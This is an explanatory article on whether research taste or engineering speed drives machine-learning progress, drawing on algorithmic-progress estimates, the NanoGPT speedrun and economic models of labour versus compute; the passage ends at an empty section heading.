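# Whether research taste or engineering speed drives progress in machine learning

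## What are research taste and engineering speed?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers improve it mostly by experiment. They change something in the way a model learns, train a model with the change, and compare it with the old one. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. Engineering is writing and debugging code, and setting up and running experiments that somebody has already chosen. Coming up with candidate ideas, called ideation, is a separate skill, since a person can have many ideas without knowing which are worth pursuing.

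The distinction used to matter mainly for hiring. It now also matters for how fast AI will improve, because AI companies are handing much of the engineering to AI systems. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, makes a similar distinction. It counts code, infrastructure and overseeing training as engineering, and deciding what to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next as research.

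### One project through the research cycle

Suppose a researcher has a small language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The model needs ten hours of training to reach a given quality, and she wants to reduce that time. Choosing this problem already takes taste, because she could have worked on the model's factual errors or its memory for long documents instead, and she couldn't tell from the code that training time was the better use of a month.

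Next she needs to come up with candidate changes, a step called ideation. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One of them listed several places to look for improvements: lower-precision arithmetic, the model's architecture, the selection of training data, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's internal numbers as it learns) and the hyperparameters (settings that people fix in advance, such as how large each adjustment is).

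She picks one, a new schedule for the size of the adjustments, and designs a test. Both steps use research taste. She has to decide what to compare the change with, how many times to repeat the run and how large a model to use. The choice of model size can easily mislead her. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A researcher who had tried it only on the smaller models would have discarded a very good idea.

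Engineering includes writing the code, launching the run and watching for crashes. For a long time this work took up most of the hours spent on research. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers to describe their work, and their accounts suggest that forming hypotheses and planning went quickly while coding and debugging were slow. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component. The interviews predate capable coding agents, and Anthropic now says this work takes almost no human time, even if it still uses computing power.

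The model reaches the old quality in nine hours and twenty minutes, and the researcher has to decide whether to trust the result. The gain may come from lucky random starting values, it may vanish in a bigger model, or the old schedule may have been so bad that any change would have improved on it. Interpreting the result is a matter of research taste, and so is deciding whether to repeat the run, scale it up or drop the idea.

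The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes a real project very like this one. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning a training setup for GPT-2 by hand, then let an autonomous AI agent work on it for one night. The agent found fine adjustments he had overlooked, including some that affect one another in ways a person easily misses. Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of these tweaks sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. Karpathy had supplied the problem and the measure of success, and the agent searched for improvements.

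### The parts of taste

Research taste includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but these skills rely on different knowledge and people learn them at different rates. Flaws in an experiment's design often show up within hours or days, so a researcher can learn from many experiments a year. It may take months or years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and researchers make only a modest number of these choices in their careers. Choosing well also requires knowing what the field has tried and what a solution would make possible. Interpreting results depends more on recognizing noise and being willing to doubt a result one likes. A researcher can therefore run excellent experiments on an unimportant question, or recognize an important question early and misread the first results.

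Models can be uneven in the same way, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. In April 2026 the company gave Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves.

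That result is strong evidence of skill in designing experiments for a fixed goal, but it is no evidence of skill in choosing problems, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The winning method also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and predicting what will transfer is a large part of judgement. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals. In interviews with the company, its engineers described a similar division of work. They delegate tasks whose results they can easily check and keep most design or "taste" tasks for themselves, though they expect to hand over more as models improve.

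### Where the border blurs

Research and engineering overlap more in laboratories than job descriptions suggest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists typical tasks for research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, prioritize among ideas and allocate computing power. Engineers implement and monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. But the report assigns interpreting unexpected results to scientists while treating the analysis of results as closer to engineering. It also lists "finding and implementing efficiency gains" as an engineering task, though the researcher with the ten-hour model was seeking such a gain.

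Debugging is the main reason research taste and engineering are hard to separate. When a run fails, either the idea was bad or the code was wrong, and it is hard to tell which. A participant in Owen's interviews raised this problem with AI agents: if an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure, should the researcher conclude that the architecture doesn't work, "or do you think that it's just the agent made a mistake?" Deciding whether to keep debugging therefore takes taste. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of several of deep learning's best-known papers, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a "top-down belief" about how things have to be keeps him debugging. He builds that belief from simplicity, elegance and correct inspiration from the brain.

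Engineering work can also produce research insight. Someone who finds out why a training run keeps failing may learn that an assumption about training was false, and the fix may become the next method. Anthropic describes most progress between the rare big ideas as a loop of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In that loop, the insight comes from debugging. Some of Forethought's interviewees would extend "bug" to include an experiment whose question turns out to have been misguided once the results are in. By that definition, a good part of taste is preventing bugs, and any figure for time saved on "debugging" partly reflects judgement.

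### Compute and the measures of progress

Every pass through the cycle uses computing power, or compute. Experiment compute is the part a laboratory can use to try ideas, rather than to train its final models or serve them to customers. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends roughly $5–6 billion a year on experiments.

What successful experiments yield is algorithmic progress: improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute puts methods and machines into one number. It is the physical compute that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

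effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency of methods

Suppose a laboratory uses four times as much hardware as last year, and its new methods need only a third of the compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, and the factor of three is the algorithmic progress. Toner and colleagues note that some companies estimate that factor by tracking how much compute they need to reach a fixed training loss, which is the size of the model's errors on its training task. This method can miss important improvements, because a change can make a model far more useful while barely changing its training loss.

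The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for general capability. It therefore reflects improvements that training loss would miss. But it also rises when a company just buys more chips, so an increase doesn't prove that ideas got better or engineering got faster.

### Two positions

One camp holds that ideas are plentiful and that progress depends mainly on how fast researchers can try them. Anthropic makes the fullest case for this view in an essay that counts the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each input) among the few "eureka" moments of AI's recent history. Anthropic says that ideas of that rank arrive years apart, and that nearly everything else is incremental work of the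 kind Claude now does well. It argues that large-scale progress is mostly a function of tools and resources, which determine how fast researchers can run experiments, how many they can run at once and how quickly the results come in. Anthropic sells such tools, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Its argument also relies heavily on "resources", because the number of experiments a laboratory can run at once depends on its chips as much as on its coders.

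Karpathy is the named researcher closest to this camp. After his overnight run, he argued that researchers at the major laboratories put too much unfounded trust in their own intuition and should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective metric exists. If he is right, much of what passes for taste is habit, and systematic search will beat it. But he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is hard to measure, where "anything that feels softer is, like, worse." His example also relied on quick runs that used little compute, so a wrong guess hardly mattered. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same tool on a company model and reported 37 experiments in a single night, according to Fortune.

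The opposing camp starts from the premise that runs are expensive. Forethought asked the five researchers it interviewed to imagine a company with 900 times its present intellectual labour, and most of them still named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, meaning that a few are worth more than all the rest together. If both are right, progress depends on which experiments get the limited compute. Some forecasters therefore express taste as a compute multiplier, which measures how many times less compute one researcher needs for experiments than another to reach the same result. However, one interviewee argued that many people already select experiments well and that noise in the data limits how much better anyone could get.

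Sutskever is the best-known researcher on the side of research taste, though his reasons differ from those of Forethought's anonymous interviewees. He told Patel that the field has more companies than ideas, and he repeated a retort to the Silicon Valley saying that ideas are cheap and execution is everything, "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?" But he does not think research compute is the scarce input. He said that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 of the graphics processors of 2017, and that the compute now available is large enough that proving an idea may not require much more. Patel reasonably objected that the Transformer became the standard because people validated it at larger and larger scales, so a company with 50 ideas and modest compute may be unable to tell which is the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but answered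 that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, has enough compute to prove its approach. He also granted that compute becomes a big differentiator when everybody works within the same paradigm, which is roughly the situation Forethought's interviewees described.

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and one experiment in 20 gives a useful result. If its engineers can prepare only 50 a month, it gets two or three useful results, and doubling their speed doubles that number. If they can already prepare 100, it gets five, and faster coding adds nothing. To get more, the laboratory must buy more chips, use less computing per experiment, or choose experiments well enough that, say, one in ten succeeds. Much of the disagreement is over which case describes the leading AI companies, and the answer may differ between a team that tunes small models and one that plans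 the next big training run.

### What depends on the answer

If engineering speed drives progress, progress should already be accelerating. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, so Anthropic should be finding better methods noticeably faster than when people wrote all the code. If research taste drives progress, the company could automate the rest of its coding and gain little until models or people get better at choosing what to try. Toner and colleagues describe this second case using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

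Anthropic argues that even if Claude has no research taste, progress will still compound if people set the direction and Claude does the rest, because each researcher can then direct far more work than before. This holds only as long as there are enough chips for the extra work. Anthropic adds that taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. If models do learn to judge research well, a lack of taste would no longer limit progress in the way the taste camp expects. The timing matters outside the laboratories because, as Toner and colleagues point out, faster progress leaves researchers, executives, policymakers and the public less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them.

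## Did past advances come from new ideas, tuning or scale?

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers usually infer it as a remainder. They collect models from many years, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists calculate productivity growth, as the part of a country's growth that extra labour and machinery don't explain. In AI the remainder covers everything from a new architecture to cleaner training text, so it doesn't show how much came from ideas and how much from tuning. The main alternative is an ablation experiment, in which researchers remove one method from a model and measure how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well. This measures the effect of a single change, but only at model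 sizes the researchers can afford to train.

### The first large estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate of the remainder. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and score at predicting text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and data:

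L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. E is the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. To add better methods, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow every year even when the real ones stay the same:

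N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model was released, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ set the rate of progress. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth of effective N and effective D gives the growth of effective compute. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

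At that pace, methods would have become about 22,000 times as efficient over 2014–2023, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the efficiency figure a naive extrapolation because their data contain no directly observed gain of that size. They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages how much each factor adds, to attribute 60–95% of the performance improvement to compute scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

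They then estimated how much compute two famous changes saved. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7. A better balance between model size and data, called Chinchilla scaling after the model that introduced it, cut it by a factor of 2 to 4. Gains like these multiply, so credit is shared most fairly on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. On that scale the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, and the two changes together for a third at most on the central estimates. Most of the gain would then have come from many other changes that the method can't identify.

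That fits the experience of older fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Katja Grace's survey of chess programs, physics simulations and similar problems, in which improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. But the formula that Ho and colleagues used assumes smooth progress. It applies the same steady yearly improvement to models of every size, so it doesn't accurately describe a method that helps large models far more than small ones.

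### Two changes that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring its parts. They changed components of a small modern transformer one at a time, including the activation function, the encoding of word positions and the optimizer. Most changes accounted for less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM (the leading earlier design, which reads a text one token at a time) to the transformer, accounted for a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate measurements gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous estimates from other papers for data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, the total stayed below 100.

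Next they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they removed the transformer's refinements since 2017, it became less efficient by about the same factor at every size. The refinements therefore helped all developers by about the same proportion, while the transformer itself gave a larger advantage to those with more compute.

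They extended these lines to the training budgets of 2023 and got a factor of 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 for everything else. The product is about 3,360, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

| | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from methods | about 22,000× | about 3,360× |
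| Transformer | 7.2× | 352× |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2–4× | 3.7× |
| Share of the two changes (logarithmic) | up to about a third | 88% |

The factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters, the largest that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Epoch AI objects in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, that this extends the results by five orders of magnitude of compute. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the factor a lot, but when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. They also concede that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so the gap might narrow if LSTMs were tuned for years as transformers have been. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because the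 gap already widens within the range they tested.

Chinchilla scaling is hard to classify as either a new idea or tuning. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, which favoured bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error in the first rule to small test models, a faulty count of parameters and one training setting that Kaplan's team had held constant. The correction resembles tuning because it changed only a ratio, but it also took research taste to doubt an accepted result and design a better experiment.

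If a few methods work better at larger scale, the gains from growing compute budgets can look like the result of a stream of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last and none with a new method. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

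### Later estimates and the role of data

Newer estimates of the total vary widely. Epoch AI collects several, with central values from 3 to about 20 times a year and error bars from about 1.1 to 300. One comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Its direct comparisons between individual models range from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median near 10, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds more agreement among estimates that hold the task fixed. They are about 2.7 times a year for pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training, on large amounts of text), 2.5 for image classification and 3.2 for the price of running open models at a given score on a science test.

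Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, wrote the Epoch AI essay. His formula assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess is still about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

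Ho checks the estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two architectures are fairly similar. He thinks much of the difference in efficiency comes from better data and from methods whose benefits grow with scale.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data with those from better model recipes. They picked one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by 3.7. The data gains came from wider scrapes of the web and better filtering, some of which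 used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by testing them. Much of what the literature calls algorithmic progress may therefore be closer to systematic trial and measurement than to invention.

This result may be weaker for large models. Patel and Han suspect that a small model gains more from careful selection because it has little capacity to spare for poor text. Their experiment also left out synthetic data and the later training stages that produced many of the gains of the last two years.

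### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a much closer view of individual improvements. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. Each record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

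Manish Shetty of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, graded these records with help from Claude Code in *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026). A shallow improvement uses an existing library or adjusts a setting, and a moderate one takes some expertise to adapt. A deep improvement is a novel idea or a surprising transfer from another field. A breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely, such as the Muon optimizer of October 2024. Muon reshapes each update to the model's parameters before applying it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that it cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

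Record 11, from November 2024, also took an idea. U-Net, an image network from 2015, compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, and direct links carry information from its early layers to the matching late ones. A contributor added the same kind of links to the transformer. This cut the time by 8%, from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes, and later records built on it. The insight was that a technique for rebuilding images might help a program that predicts text.

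Record 58, from January 2026, introduced paired head attention, for which METR found no clear precedent. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries (what a token is looking for), keys (what each token offers) and values (the information it passes on). Paired head attention interleaves the queries, keys and values of two heads, so that the pair works on a sequence twice as long.

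Record 18, by contrast, lowered a setting called the logit softcap from 30 to 15. The softcap limits how extreme the model's raw scores for possible next tokens can become. It was already in the code, so the contributor only had to try another value. Record 7 was even simpler, because the contributor just upgraded PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, to version 2.5.0. According to Cunningham and Shetty, that saved 8%, as much as the U-Net links. Adopting FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for computing attention efficiently, saved 30%, more than Muon did. The size of a gain is therefore a poor guide to how much thought went into it.

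Simple changes produced most of the 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderate improvements together account for a factor of about 21. Because the factors multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR also labelled where each idea came from, and the percentages below are calculated from its speedup factors.

| Kind of improvement | Speedup | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
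|---|---|---|
| *By depth* | | |
| Shallow or moderate | about 21× | about 88% |
| Deep or breakthrough | about 1.5× | about 12% |
| *By origin* | | |
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | about 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | about 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | about 14% |

People made the breakthrough, all the deep improvements and most of the shallow ones. Four records up to March 2026 are credited jointly to an AI agent and a human, and METR graded all four as shallow or moderate. Recent human records were similar, so four cases prove little. AI systems have kept contributing. In June, Wang (2026) reported that the AI company Recursive had set a new record of 77.34 seconds, and described it as "AI-for-AI work".

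Invention became more common as the contest went on. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contributors were mostly catching up with published research, but a third of the later records were inventions. This is probably because people used up the ready-made improvements first. By the time they turned to new ideas, there was less time left to save, and those ideas brought modest gains.

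A shallow change isn't necessarily an engineering change. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which covers part of the 2025 record history, lists the rough time savings from 16 changes. The changes it classes as machine learning saved about 19 seconds in total, and those it classes as engineering saved about 9. The machine learning changes include simple adjustments such as varying the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), while the engineering changes include specialised chip code that few people could write.

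METR's labels also have limits. One person assigned them with an AI system's help. An idea counts as a breakthrough only after others have adopted it, so recent records are less likely to qualify.

The speedrun seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute 88% of gains to two large changes, whereas shallow and moderate improvements account for 88% here. But the speedrun starts from a transformer and keeps the model small, so it leaves out the switch from the LSTM and any method that helps only at scale. Its runs are also short and inexpensive, which suits trial and error. Both results can be true if a rare change of architecture makes a large gain possible and many small changes then make the new design work better.

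### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that clever design matters much less than scale. He wrote that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into AI systems, which helps at first and then stops helping. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake the handcrafted ones. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs designed around human chess knowledge, and Sutton described similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers found the losing approach more satisfying.

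*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent statistics for the view that past advances came from scale. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separates the effects of training compute, shared progress over time, each developer's advantage and features of the individual model. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute for the best models grew roughly 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

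Methods mattered more away from the frontier. Compute explained only 32% of the differences between models over the whole sample, and Mertens and colleagues found that one company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold. Better methods can therefore replace a lot of compute when the aim is a smaller model that does the same job.

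The usual reply to Sutton is that someone still has to find the methods that scale. This is consistent with his argument, because search and learning are methods too, and some versions use extra compute much better than others. LSTMs and transformers both learn from data, but if Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to match one using transformers.

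Mertens and colleagues used data that begin in late 2022, when the transformer was already standard and Chinchilla scaling had been public for months. Their analysis therefore credits scale with returns that earlier discoveries had made possible. Ho and colleagues raise the same problem with their own figure for the transformer, which may be too low if the architecture made large amounts of compute easier to use. Patel and Han go further and suggest that making large amounts of compute usable was the main contribution of model research. Larger training runs tend to fail in new ways, as updates become unstable or memory runs out, and much of the research fixed those problems. Such a fix may save no compute at a small scale but still determine whether a large run is possible.

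According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026. Some evidence suggests that scale isn't the only source of progress now. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, though it thinks better data is a more likely explanation than new methods that scale.

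The reply to Sutton shows that discovery matters, but not whether people find scalable methods through unusual judgement or by trying enough candidates. Small tests can hide a method's value, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods that scale might even make a small model worse. A researcher would then need either a large experiment or a good reason to persist after a poor result.

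### Failed ideas and hidden work

The record of past advances is a poor measure of taste because it contains only successes. METR calls this survivorship bias, since contributors to the speedrun may have tried many ideas that failed and don't have to submit them. Suppose one person tests 100 settings to find a 2% saving and another finds the same saving on the second attempt. Their records look identical, although the second person used a fiftieth of the compute. Better selection of experiments would show up in this difference, which neither the speedrun nor the statistical studies can detect.

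Engineering work can also go uncounted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a laboratory that does a lot of skilled work to keep its chips as busy this year as last, even though the chips are faster and each run uses more of them. An outside observer sees only a bigger training run and attributes all of the improvement to compute. The speedrun is less prone to this error because it measures time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that most of the time saved there came from doing fewer calculations, and only a minor part from doing them faster. But the speedrun uses eight chips, and keeping tens of thousands busy is a different engineering problem.

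A small change can also depend on a long history of judgement. The 6.7-fold gain credited to the speedrun's imported techniques shows how useful it was to borrow ideas from other people's research, but not how hard those ideas were to find. FlexAttention counts as a shallow improvement because the contributor mainly switched to it, but METR notes that the tool itself is sophisticated. In another record, an AI agent called Station discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the model's settings, which human contributors had missed for months. The grade for such a record depends on the final code change and leaves out the work of noticing that something was wrong.

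## How much does faster engineering help when computing power is limited?

Small, simple changes produced most of the speedup in the NanoGPT contest, and AI agents can now code changes like these in minutes. Faster engineering should therefore bring many more of them, but somebody still has to choose each change, test it and interpret the result, and writing the code faster does not shorten the training run. The benefit of faster coding depends on how much other work remains and on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

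### Amdahl's law

Imagine a research project that takes 100 days: 40 for coding and 60 for everything else, such as planning, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. If a new tool makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 4 days and the project takes 64. The project is then 100/64 = 1.56 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the other 60 days would remain, and the speed-up would be 100/60 = 1.67. Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula:

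speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time that coding takes and s is how many times faster it becomes. Going from tenfold to infinite coding speed makes the project only 7% faster. Coding's share of the time matters much more. If coding took 80% of the time, coding ten times faster would make the project 3.6 times faster, and infinitely fast coding would make it 5 times faster. The share also shrinks as tools improve. In the 64-day project, coding takes only 6% of the time, so another tenfold improvement would save less than four days.

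The law assumes that people carry out the same project in the same way. But a researcher with a fast coding tool might prepare a second experiment while the first one runs, or replace one large run with several small ones and a careful analysis. Economists allow for such changes with a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of a process to its output.

### Labour and compute as inputs

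The most common choice in this debate is the constant-elasticity production function. Its output Y is the amount of effective research, and its inputs are labour L and experiment compute K:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour becomes nearly useless once compute runs short. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a).

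If both inputs have equal weight and labour rises from 1 to 10 while compute stays at 1, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3 at an elasticity of 2. Output is √10 = 3.2 at an elasticity of 1, and 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10× labour | Output with 100× labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | none |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | none |
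| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time on labour, so output can never double. At 0.83, compute still sets a limit, but research could become 32 times as productive before reaching it.

These figures are for a tenfold increase in all research labour, but coding is only part of that labour. Suppose coding takes 40% of researchers' working hours and becomes ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, total labour grows by a factor of 1.56. With compute fixed, output then rises by 27% at an elasticity of 2, by 25% at 1 and by 22% at 0.5. The elasticity therefore hardly matters for a tool that speeds up only coding, but it becomes decisive when AI systems multiply all kinds of research labour by a hundred or more.

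Equal weights are also a convenient assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that if a company divides its budget well, each input's weight roughly equals its share of spending. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If labour has a weight of one third, ten times the labour multiplies output by only 2.2 at an elasticity of 1 and by 1.4 at an elasticity of 0.5.

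### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute the companies used. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, the production function implies:

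ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

In this model, a company raises its compute per employee by σ% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, meaning that compute can easily take the place of people.

They then redefined the compute input as the number of experiments close in size to a laboratory's biggest models, because a laboratory that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the biggest model is good enough, the factor is 1,000. With this definition, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. An elasticity below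 zero is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour brings no progress without more near-frontier experiments.

The estimates disagree because compute became cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. In both versions, wages took up a shrinking share of spending. If the price is measured per unit of compute, companies spent a larger share on compute as it became much cheaper relative to staff, so they were readily switching to it. But the biggest models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on experiments even as they became more expensive, so they apparently cannot do without them.

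Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't change the answer, but it did so completely. The version with near-frontier experiments has a serious data problem. OpenAI's research compute was reportedly a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Both results could be biased if the true ratio varied, though not if it was constant at some other value. Their staff counts also include people who do no research.

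The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in their checks, but the first was less stable. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell below 1, to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements rather than substitutes. The paper still describes this result as qualitatively similar.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further. If σ is above 1, this loop can accelerate without limit as long as the returns to research outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps the research effort. Growth could then explode only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would have caused an explosion. Whitfill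 and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September by nine authors including Whitfill and Wu, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive and lists no other estimate of this elasticity. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still cited the 2025 study on the compute bottleneck and left experiment compute out of its model. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data are less reliable than most people realize.

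The September paper proposes that a laboratory give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive. A much cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Does research need large experiments?

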